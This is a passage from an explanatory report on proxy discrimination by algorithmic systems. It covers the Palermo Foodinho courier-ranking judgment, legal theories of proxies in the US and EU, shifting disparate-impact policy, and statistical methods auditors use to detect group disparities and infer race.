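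Even these answers don't divide neatly into choice and constraint. Some people who cited the nature of the job will have chosen that job over a daytime one. Another 8.2% worked such hours because it made family or childcare arrangements easier. A mother who chooses to work nights because her husband is home to look after the children might choose differently if she could afford a nursery.

Pay also affects how easily people can change their hours. In 2017–18, 70% of the best-paid quarter of full-time employees could vary when they started and stopped work, compared with 48% of those in the second-lowest quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pricing research can overlook this difference. *From Explaining to Enabling* (October 2026), a paper on insurance prices that customers can act on, uses the same artificial policies as Boucher and Pigeon and classes a driver's rush-hour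 pattern as "actionable", along with hard braking and acceleration. A school receptionist can brake more gently, but she can't avoid rush hour by starting later, as a programmer with flexible hours can.

Insurers could separate the risk of driving at a certain hour from the risk of the driver by following people whose employers move them between shifts. If a warehouse puts its staff on nights and their claims per mile rise, night driving has made the same people costlier to insure, since they didn't choose the change in hours. If their claims stay flat, an insurer that charges more for night driving is charging them for other people's risk. The insurer would need to know about the change of shift, which its app doesn't record, and would have to allow for drivers who quit or switch to the bus.

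A comparable test for drivers' pay would change the danger or the location without changing the driver. For instance, a platform could add a safety feature in some cities first and see whether women there start to accept trips in better-paid areas. Food-delivery platforms raise the same problem more directly when they rank couriers by availability at busy times, and courts have had to decide cases about such rankings without this kind of evidence.

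## Court rulings and legal arguments about proxies

On 17 November 2023, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled that the food-delivery company Foodinho had discriminated against couriers through the score it used to rank them. Foodinho is part of the Glovo group (ANSA, *Foodinho's point system for riders ruled discriminatory*, 2023). Both sides agreed that the company knew nothing about its couriers' personal circumstances, so the case tested whether a system that ignores group membership can break equality law.

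### The Palermo judgment

Foodinho's couriers booked time slots through an app, and those with a higher "excellence score" could book before the others. The score had four components:

- customers' reviews
- the number of deliveries in the previous 28 days
- work around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays, which Foodinho called "high-demand hours"
- failures to turn up for a booked slot

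Three trade unions argued that the second and third components put couriers at a disadvantage if their age, a disability or family duties made them slower or less available. Suppose a single father can work only while his son is at school. He makes 60 deliveries in 28 days, all at weekday lunchtimes, while a student makes 100, many on Saturday nights. The student can then book before him for every slot, including weekday lunchtimes, the only slots he can work.

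Foodinho replied that the score affected only who booked first, not how many orders anyone received, and that few slots filled up. The judge, Fabio Montalto, answered that choosing your hours before other people is itself an advantage, and that a disadvantage exists even if it is rare. Foodinho had also undermined its own argument by defending the penalty for missing a slot as protection for other couriers who wanted to work then, a defence that makes sense only if slots sometimes fill up.

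Foodinho's ignorance of its couriers' circumstances was not a defence either. Montalto held that a company can't choose to make couriers compete for the best hours while deliberately ignoring the differences between them. He called the system "blind" and found that this blindness indirectly discriminated by age, disability and personal or family situation. The Italian law he applied covers access to self-employed work as well as employment, so Foodinho couldn't avoid it by treating couriers as self-employed.

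The unions also claimed religious discrimination, saying that Muslims and Adventists could not work on Fridays, Jews on Saturdays, or Christians on Sundays. Montalto accepted this at least for Jewish couriers who keep the sabbath, because they had fewer high-demand hours to choose from than everyone else. He thought Friday observance made no difference, because the high-demand hours fell on Saturday and Sunday. He also thought Christians could work on Sundays without breaking their religion's rules.

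The judgment doesn't discuss two complications in its religious finding. First, its reasoning about Jewish couriers should also apply to Seventh-day Adventists, who keep a sabbath from Friday evening to Saturday evening. Second, the Jewish sabbath ends at nightfall, which in Palermo comes before six in December and after nine in June, so an observant courier would miss Saturday dinner shifts in summer but could work them in winter.

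### No victims, no statistics and no business reason

Foodinho objected that the claim was hypothetical, because the unions hadn't named a single courier who had lost out or produced any figures. But Italian law lets unions sue over collective discrimination even when nobody can readily identify the victims. Montalto held that the unions needed to show only a real and concrete potential for harm, so nobody had to calculate a selection-rate ratio.

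This makes it much easier to challenge a group-blind system, whose operator usually has no group data to calculate a ratio from. But the case provides no evidence of how many couriers the score harmed, or by how much. Reasoning about who is likely to lose can also go wrong. Palermo's older couriers, for example, may have worked more weekend dinners than the students did.

A company can defend a rule that causes indirect discrimination by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Foodinho barely attempted this defence, mentioning freedom of enterprise only in general terms. It otherwise insisted that the score existed for the couriers' benefit, to give them all access to work on objective criteria. Montalto pointed out that he could have weighed a business need if the company had put one forward.

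Many people order dinner on Saturdays, and a court would probably accept meeting that demand as a legitimate aim. But Foodinho would also have had to explain why it needed this particular score. It could instead have paid more for Saturday dinner shifts, which would attract couriers at busy times without making those who can't work then the last to choose Tuesday lunch shifts. That might cost more, and a better-prepared company could have argued that the cost was unreasonable.

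Foodinho did win one part of the case, by explaining why its limits differed between cities. Couriers had to pass a facial recognition check at least once a day, and Foodinho allowed six failed attempts in Padua, eight in Palermo and 18 in L'Aquila. The unions called this discrimination by geographic origin. Montalto disagreed, because couriers in different cities don't compete with one another and the limits depended on where people worked, not where they came from. Foodinho had based the limits on cases of couriers illegally passing on their accounts, and he considered the check a proportionate way to fight the exploitation of workers by illegal middlemen.

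The penalty for missing a slot made up only 5% of the score, but the judge found it discriminatory too, because it treated a courier on strike like one who had overslept. Italian law protects personal beliefs and counts union activity as an expression of them. Foodinho argued that strikers could avoid the penalty by checking in and then refusing orders, but the judge said that a company can't dictate how people strike.

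The judge ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination, draw up a plan to remove its effects after consulting the unions, and pay the unions €40,000. He refused to order an impact assessment of the company's automated systems because the statute did not empower him to. He also refused to impose a penalty of €500 for each day of delay, since the company would have to rethink much of how it organised work. A single judge made this decision at first instance, and it does not bind other courts.

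### The earlier ruling on Deliveroo

A court in Bologna had reached a similar result on 31 December 2020. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) describes how Deliveroo scored riders on reliability and participation. Riders with the highest scores chose their sessions first, and those with the lowest had little chance of booking any. The unions argued that the score made no allowance for lawful absences, such as for a strike, a disability or a child's illness. The court found the booking conditions discriminatory.

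The argument in Bologna was about absences, while the Palermo ruling also protects couriers who always turn up but deliver less. A company can stop counting an absence once it knows the reason, but that does not help a disabled courier who works every slot she books and makes fewer deliveries in each. To help her, the company would have to give deliveries less weight, adjust the delivery count or find another way to allocate slots.

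### Was working on Saturday a proxy?

Montalto didn't need to decide whether any part of the score was a proxy for age, disability or religion. Elsewhere, the answer can determine the outcome, because the law may treat a decision based on a proxy as if it were based on the protected characteristic itself, and such decisions are much harder to defend. Scholars disagree about which signals deserve this treatment.

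On Prince and Schwarcz's definition, proxy discrimination requires that a trait be useful to the firm at least partly because of its link with a protected characteristic. Saturday work probably wasn't useful to Foodinho because of its link with religion. A courier who has worked the last four Saturdays will probably work the next one, whatever her religion, so that record would be about as useful even if the score included religion. Past deliveries likewise measure output more directly than age or disability could. The Palermo score had a disparate impact but, on this definition, probably didn't involve proxy discrimination.

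They also argue that society should worry about proxy discrimination even when it is profitable and unintended. In their view, laws that ban the use of predictive characteristics exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes for protected groups, so those outcomes are troubling however they come about. This seems a good reason to worry about the Palermo couriers too, even though the definition leaves them out.

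Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that this approach misses cases that most people would call proxy discrimination. In her example, a bank's model uses postcodes but no information on race, and rejects disproportionately many Black and Latino applicants. Postcodes would still predict repayment if the bank added race, because they also reflect income and wealth. However, Hellman restates the test to require that a signal be useful *only* because of its link with the group, whereas Prince and Schwarcz require this only "in part". If adding race made the postcode less predictive, they could still call its use proxy discrimination.

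Hellman compares their statistical account with two others. On the historical account, which the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends, a signal is a proxy if it picks out certain people because of past discrimination against their group. Postcodes qualify in many American cities, but Saturday work doesn't, because the conflict comes from a religious rule and from when people order dinner. A disabled courier's delivery count is harder to classify, because streets and buildings designed without disabled people in mind may be part of what slows her down.

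The third account, from American constitutional law, depends on intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs at a time when more than 97% of veterans were men. The court held that this would be sex discrimination only if legislators had chosen the rule because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

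The Supreme Court took a similar approach to age in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss. A company had dismissed an employee shortly before his pension rights became secure. The court held that years of service are distinct from age, although the two correlate. The case would have been different if the company had targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older. By this reasoning, a machine-learning model almost never uses a proxy unless someone tells it to, and Foodinho didn't use one either.

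Hellman thinks all three accounts match ways people really use the word "proxy", but that none of them can settle when the law should treat a signal as if it were the protected characteristic. That depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some characteristics. In her view, someone discriminates when a characteristic causes them to treat a person differently, even if it wasn't their reason. She thinks the law singles out race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. She therefore thinks the law should treat a signal as the characteristic if the characteristic helps to cause the treatment and using the signal expresses much the same thing as using the characteristic would.

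For example, she counts marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, as a proxy because it expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Preferring applicants whose parents didn't go to university isn't a proxy for race, even if a university does it to admit more Black and Latino students. The bank's postcodes are a closer case, but she finds it plausible that they are a proxy because people still associate them with redlining.

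In Palermo, some couriers missed Saturday dinner shifts because of their religion, which lowered their scores, so Hellman's first condition holds. But rewarding people who work on a busy evening hardly expresses contempt for Jews. On her account, Foodinho would probably still have to justify the disparate impact, whereas a rule that penalised requests for time off to worship would be much closer to a proxy. People will often disagree about what a rule expresses, and this is especially hard to judge with a machine-learning model, because people outside the company may never see its weights.

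### When European law allows no justification

The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters particularly in the European Union, because companies can rarely justify direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines when using a proxy for a protected characteristic also counts as direct discrimination.

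One legal approach to proxies has two steps. A claimant must first show that a signal has an "inextricable link" with a protected characteristic, as pregnancy has with sex. She must then show that the signal had a significant influence on a decision that went against her. The second step excludes signals that a model could have used to infer her group but didn't.

Courts differ on how closely a proxy must match a protected characteristic. British judges look for an exact correspondence, in which everyone who loses out belongs to the protected group. The classic case is *James v. Eastleigh* (1990), about a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay, while women of the same age didn't. The correspondence was exact because everyone the policy harmed was a man, even though it didn't harm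 all men.

The Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs isn't direct discrimination. But it held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may be, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban wouldn't count as direct discrimination under the British test, because it also affects someone wearing a large political badge. However, in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

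Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts in effect require a deterministic link between a proxy and a protected characteristic, not just a strong correlation. For example, a man of 62 would have swum for free if he had been a woman, and a Muslim woman wouldn't wear a headscarf if it weren't for her religion. They admit that the courts haven't stated this requirement explicitly and don't apply it consistently.

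An auditor who looks only at an average measure of association can miss a strong proxy. In a well-known set of American census data from 1994, one field records each person's relationship to the householder. Two of its categories are almost perfect proxies for sex: "husband" contains 19,715 males and one female, and "wife" contains 2,328 females and three males. Yet the association between the whole field and sex is only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because other categories, such as "own child" and "unmarried", include both sexes.

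The Palermo score is far from inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, because students going to parties and parents without a babysitter also miss Saturday dinner shifts. Montalto said explicitly that Foodinho hadn't discriminated directly.

Richer data could change this. Weerts and colleagues point out that signals in combination can be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic even if none is on its own. Suppose a delivery app's model detects that a courier is never active between sunset on Friday and nightfall on Saturday, with both times shifting through the year. She is almost certainly keeping a sabbath. If the model lowered her score for this pattern, she could argue that the company had discriminated directly, in which case the demand for Saturday dinners would no longer be a defence. It isn't clear how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

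### The retreat from disparate impact in Washington

In the United States, the federal government now opposes the kind of claim that succeeded in Palermo. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Taft's *Executive Order 14281* explains. The EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases about a month later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026). Further steps followed:

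- **Employment:** From 30 September 2025, the EEOC no longer investigated complaints based solely on disparate impact, as DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports. On 30 June 2026 it withdrew two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
- **Federally funded programmes:** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) dates this to 9 December 2025.
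- **Housing:** On 14 January 2026, the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules, which it had formalised in 2013 (HUD (2026) gives the history).
- **Credit:** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its lending rules with effect from 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the law.

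On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional. The opinion is not a court ruling or an act of Congress. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under federal or state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, 2026).

If courts adopted the opinion, those claims would become much harder to win. According to the Justice Department, an employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal results, and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer but produces less inequality. A preference for people who work on Saturday evenings would easily meet the employer's part of this test.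 The Palermo unions would probably have lost before the court considered alternatives, because they had no figures on results.

The federal government still uses the idea of a proxy, however. Hellman quotes a memorandum of 29 July 2025 in which Attorney General Pam Bondi warned organisations that receive federal funds about neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting. Bondi considers these unlawful proxies if an organisation uses them intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB's new rule treats proxies in lending similarly, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) describes.

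Under the intentional account of proxies, a trait is a proxy only if someone chooses it to stand in for a protected characteristic. This covers a university that favours applicants from certain districts in order to admit more Black students, but not a lender whose model starts using the same districts without anyone intending it.

### The states diverge

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which covers California, New York and Illinois among others. They argue that disparate-impact liability remains constitutional and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also see it as a way to uncover well-disguised deliberate discrimination. The guidance creates no new rights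 or duties, but in it the Attorneys General tell companies that their states intend to keep enforcing existing ones.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026), Illinois will forbid employers from using criteria that have a discriminatory effect, even if the discrimination is unintended, from 1 January 2027, and New Jersey and New York adopted disparate-impact rules in late 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*, the New Jersey rules also cover housing and lending, and explain how the disparate-impact test applies to software that screens job applications.

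Some state rules explicitly mention proxies. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers that use AI in hiring and similar decisions from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Postcodes are the best-known proxy, but Prince and Schwarcz would expect a model to find less obvious substitutes. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy more broadly as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. This test is much easier to meet than an inextricable link, and it doesn't depend on why the correlation exists.

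Other states require less. People break Texas's AI law only if they develop or use an AI system with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact isn't enough to prove intent, as National Law Review explains. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but its governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law drops that duty and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them certain rights, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes.

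The same hiring software may therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in the next, even if it treats applicants identically in both.

### Europe's timetable and decisions on job adverts

The EU has postponed its main AI rules on the subject through an AI Act amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the obligations for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment and credit will now apply from 2 December 2027. Some other systems have until 2028. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

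The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Courier ranking seems to fit that description closely, but a simple weighted score might not count as AI under the act. Equality law applies whether or not a system counts as AI, and the Palermo and Bologna courts applied it without asking how sophisticated the software was.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses gig work more directly. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to require platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated systems affect workers, including their equal treatment. Such an evaluation is similar to the impact assessment that Montalto had no power to order.

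European equality bodies have also ruled on how Facebook delivers job adverts. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that this delivery indirectly discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. Their findings don't bind Meta, unlike a court judgment or its 2022 settlement with the American government. But both bodies treat the platform as responsible for unequal delivery when the advertiser hasn't asked to target one sex.

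In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets companies justify indirect discrimination, much as Italian law does. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's 2022 guidance on AI in public services, public bodies must consider equality whether they buy or build a system.

A British claimant may also succeed without explaining why a rule disadvantages her group. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. Unlike the Palermo unions, who could explain the disadvantage but had no statistics, these claimants relied on the pass rates. The Supreme Court held that they didn't have to find the reason for the gap.

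## How auditors find proxies and measure group differences

To close a gap like the one in *Essop*, a company has to find out where the gap arises by tracking people from when they qualify for a benefit until it helps them.

### Following people through each stage

Suppose the health app from the earlier examples offers free coaching to people with high blood pressure. Its auditors first define the benefit as lower blood pressure after three months, not taps on a prompt. They then count how many people in each group were eligible, got an offer, were free to answer it, accepted, and got better because of the coaching.

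| Stage | Group A | Group B | Share of previous stage, A | Share of previous stage, B | B's share divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | – | – |
| Offered coaching | 600 | 800 | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |
| Free to respond | 540 | 560 | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| Accepted | 324 | 336 | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Helped | 162 | 168 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Coaching helped 16.2% of eligible people in group A and 16.8% in group B, so an auditor who looked only at the final rates would find nothing wrong. The overall ratio of B to A is the product of the ratios at each stage, 1.33 × 0.78 × 1 × 1 ≈ 1.04, so an advantage at one stage can cancel a disadvantage at another. The app made more offers to group B, perhaps because people in that group were more seriously ill, but 240 of them were at work when the offer arrived. If those 240 had been free and had responded like everyone else,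 144 would have accepted and coaching would have helped another 72.

Companies usually log offers and replies, but rarely whether the person was free when the offer arrived. The auditors could ask people, use shift rotas or send some offers at random hours. They also need a comparison group to measure whom the coaching helped, since some people's blood pressure falls without it. They should also check the eligibility rule, because the people it excludes don't appear in the table.

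### Pooled rates and small groups

Combining different jobs can hide a disparity in much the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by pymetrics, a company that used how they played to decide whom to recommend.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the American warning level of 0.8. But American guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data to compare Black applicants, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8, and these positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. Grouping the positions by type of occupation hid nearly all of these disparities. They occurred even though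 pymetrics' games contained no obvious demographic information and the company tried to remove bias from each model.

Auditors check for statistical significance because ratios from small groups are unreliable. Suppose an employer recommends 20 of 30 white applicants and 15 of 30 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with these numbers, runs from 0.48 to 1.16, so the employer's process could be much worse for Black applicants or slightly better. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.86.

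Splitting the data by position, group and stage makes each sample smaller and multiplies the number of tests, some of which will give false positives. Before Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, 17.6% of positions seemed to disadvantage Black applicants. After the correction, 10.6% did. But about 62% of all applicants hadn't reported belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, and the researchers had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who gave their race. They think they probably undercounted the harm.

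A result that isn't statistically significant is not evidence of fairness. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose that auditors fix a tolerable gap in advance and require the company to show that its gap is smaller. The verdict can be pass, fail or insufficient information. The employer with 30 applicants in each group would get "insufficient information".

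### Whom to compare

An auditor can compare whole groups or only people who are alike in relevant respects. Insurers usually prefer the second method because they think reckless drivers should pay more than careful ones. Huang and Hooker used this method to examine quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 still charged more in minority postcodes than in white postcodes of comparable risk, by between $34 and $158 a year.

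Adjusting for more factors doesn't always make a comparison fairer. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) assigned each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the gap to $2.55, and also adjusting for the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment reduced it to $1.74.

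An auditor who compared only people of the same age and sex in the same postcode would find no gap, because nothing else affects the premiums in these data. An insurer that had redlined every Black neighbourhood in the state would also pass this audit, because postcode is the proxy and adjusting for it removes the effect the auditor is looking for.

Whether to adjust for income is harder to decide. If drivers in poor areas make more claims, an insurer has an argument for adjusting for income, but poverty may also be part of how segregation raises Black drivers' premiums. The choice of adjustment can change whether a system looks fair. The hospital system looked fair among patients with the same predicted cost, but not among patients who were equally ill. It is sensible for auditors to publish the gap before and after each adjustment and explain why they made it, so that readers who disagree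 can use a different figure.

### Predicting the group from the inputs

Auditors can't tell from a large gap alone which signals produced it. They can look for proxies by training a program to predict the protected characteristic from the system's inputs, as in the prediction studies described earlier. Here too, a good prediction doesn't show that the system uses the information.

Many companies check inputs for proxies one at a time, and some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. They often measure the average association between an input and a protected characteristic, which can miss individual values that reveal the characteristic, such as "husband" and "wife" in the census data.

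Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, suggests in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* dividing an input such as length of credit history into ranges of values and looking at the range with the highest share of group members. The auditor has to decide how high a share is too high, and a fixed limit is harder to reach for small groups than for large ones. Suppose the limit is 95%. If a group makes up half the population, a range reaches the limit when its values are 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. If the group makes up 3% of the population, they have to be 614 times as common.

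Sharma's solution is to fix this multiple, B, and calculate the limit T from the group's share of the population, π:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the limit is 95% for a group that makes up half the population but 37% for a group that makes up 3%. The measured share also depends on the width of the ranges. A single range containing everyone gives only the group's overall share, while a range containing only one person, who belongs to the group, gives 100%. Narrow ranges help auditors find small pockets of group members but also produce more false alarms.

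Checking inputs one at a time also misses combinations that reveal the group. Predicting the group from all the inputs together can detect these, but the auditor still has to work out which combination is responsible.

### Changing an input

Auditors can test whether a system uses an input such as postcode by shuffling the postcodes, so that each person gets somebody else's, and seeing how much the decisions change. They need to be able to run the system, but they don't need to read its code.

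This method can understate the importance of an input that has a near-copy. Suppose a lender's model gives equal weight to a neighbourhood's average income and its average house price, and the two rise and fall together. Shuffling income disturbs only half of their joint effect. If the auditor deletes income and retrains the model, the decisions may hardly change, because the model can double the weight on house prices. Shuffling or deleting both inputs together would avoid this, provided the auditor knows that they move together.

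Shuffling can also create records of people who couldn't exist. If an auditor shuffles drivers' ages but leaves their years of experience alone, some records will show 18-year-olds with 40 years of driving experience. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that the auditor is then testing the model on cases unlike any in its training data. The change in the model's output may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats real drivers.

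*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a way to audit individual decisions. The auditor scores each applicant twice, once normally and once after neutralising a list of suspected proxies, and flags anyone whose outcome changes. An audit of 10,000 decisions takes only 20,000 runs, but it can't detect a proxy that isn't on the list.

If changing an input changes the decision, the input matters, but not necessarily because of its link with a group. To investigate that link, auditors can fit a statistical model to a company's prices and see whether the weight on the input changes when they add the protected characteristic, as in the earlier example of powerful cars. Huang and Hooker found that the usual way of judging such a change is much too conservative.

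Suppose the weight on an input changes by $4, and each of the two weights has a standard error of $5. If the weights were independent, the standard error of the change would be about $7, so the change could easily be noise. But both weights come from the same people and the same prices, so they tend to be too high or too low together. With a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the change is

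√(5² + 5² − 2 × 0.98 × 5 × 5) = $1

and a change of $4 is very unlikely to be noise. With the usual formula, Huang and Hooker found evidence of proxy discrimination at none of the 34 Illinois insurers. With the corrected one, the change was significant at all 34 and large enough to flag at 16. Their data described postcodes instead of individual drivers, and they present the results as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any insurer.

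### Looking for a proxy inside the model

The "proxy use" test from *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, described earlier, identifies components of a model that are associated with a protected group and also influence the decision. Software checks each component, such as one branch of a decision tree, and people judge the ones that exceed the thresholds for both association and influence.

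The paper applies this to the promotion rules in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The outcome of the rules as a whole had an association of 0.044 with minority status, on a scale from 0 to 1. The parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Everyone who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was white, so qualifying revealed a firefighter's group, although failing to qualify didn't. These associations are all small, so an auditor with a high threshold would have missed the problem.

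The test can also miss many components that are individually weak but have a large combined influence, which is how redundant encoding often works. Outsiders can rarely use it because it requires both the model's code and data on people's groups. It also relies on developers to cooperate, because someone could hide a proxy by rearranging the program. The 2017 software handled fairly simple models, such as decision trees and linear regression, and the paper leaves deep learning to future work.

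### The rules on sensitive data

An auditor who wants to compare groups has to know which group each user belongs to, and collecting that information creates risks. Someone could steal a list of users' religions, or the company could use it to discriminate. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) notes that many platforms avoid collecting demographic data for such reasons. LinkedIn and Meta have asked users to volunteer it, and Apple has analysed it on users' own devices.

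Xin and colleagues explain that US lenders must collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally may not for other loans. Regulators therefore inferred race in a series of car loan cases, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether such guesses could support large penalties. Now that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its lending rules, lenders have less reason to test for group differences for federal regulators.

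Some states still expect companies to test for discrimination. Colorado and New York require insurers to show that their pricing doesn't discriminate against protected groups. Colorado's draft testing framework and New York's guidance both allow insurers to use inferred race in these tests. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, a practice that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

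In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't restricted in this way, so they are easier to audit. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use the restricted data to detect and correct bias when other data isn't enough. They have to limit who sees the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The July 2026 amendment widened this permission. Inferring the characteristics doesn't necessarily avoid the restrictions, because the inferences may also count as personal data that require consent.

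### Estimating race from a name and address

The most common American method for inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. For a surname s, a place g and a race r, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum at the bottom covers every racial group r′. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that someone with this surname who lives there is Black is

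(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 67%

If she lived in a neighbourhood where the two rates were the other way round, it would be 18%. The formula uses the share of each racial group that lives in the neighbourhood, not the neighbourhood's racial make-up. The surname figures already reflect how common each group is, so using the racial make-up would count this twice.

The method assumes that, within a racial group, surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated. This isn't quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

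Xin and colleagues used their North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to test a version that also uses first names. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. It labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

Such errors mix the groups together. About 74% of the people labelled Black are Black, and so are 11% of those labelled white. If Black drivers pay $100 more than everyone else and the errors are unrelated to price, an auditor will measure a gap of only 0.74 × $100 − 0.11 × $100 = $63.

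In the North Carolina data, however, the errors were related to price. Mixing the groups would alone have reduced the gap in monthly premiums from $2.66 to $1.71, but the gap between people labelled Black and people labelled white was $3.42. White voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods are more likely to be labelled Black and also have those neighbourhoods' higher premiums, while Black voters in white suburbs are more likely to be labelled white and have lower premiums. The auditor therefore measures a difference between neighbourhoods as well as between races. The premium gap that Washington, D.C.'s insurance department estimated from names and addresses could be too large or too small for the same reasons.

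### Correcting for errors in advertising audits

The paired-ad tests described earlier often relied on voter records that include race. Most states don't have such records, so Imana and colleagues studied what happens when auditors use BISG to build their target audience instead. In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, 47% of the people BISG labelled Black at a 50% probability threshold were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. Error rates depend heavily on the version of the method and the data used.

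Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these errors can't create a false skew but always make a real one look smaller. Suppose a platform shows a job advert to 8.7% of the Black people in the target audience and 11.3% of the white people, and shows a comparison advert to 10% of each. If the auditor knew everyone's race and targeted equal numbers of each group, Black people would make up 43.5% of the first advert's viewers and 50% of the second's, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. With the North Carolina error rates, the measured gap would be only about 2.2 points. If each advert reached 650 people, only the true gap would be statistically significant.

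The correction works backwards from the platform's totals. Let x be the share of Black people who saw the first advert and y the share of everyone else. About half of the people labelled Black really are Black, so:

- share of people labelled Black who saw it = 0.50x + 0.50y
- share of people labelled white who saw it = 0.14x + 0.86y

The auditor knows both shares on the left, so she can solve for x and y. She then estimates how many viewers of each advert were actually Black or white and repeats the significance test with those numbers. In this example, the gap rises to about 5.5 points and becomes significant. It doesn't return to 6.5, because her audience contained fewer Black people than she had intended.

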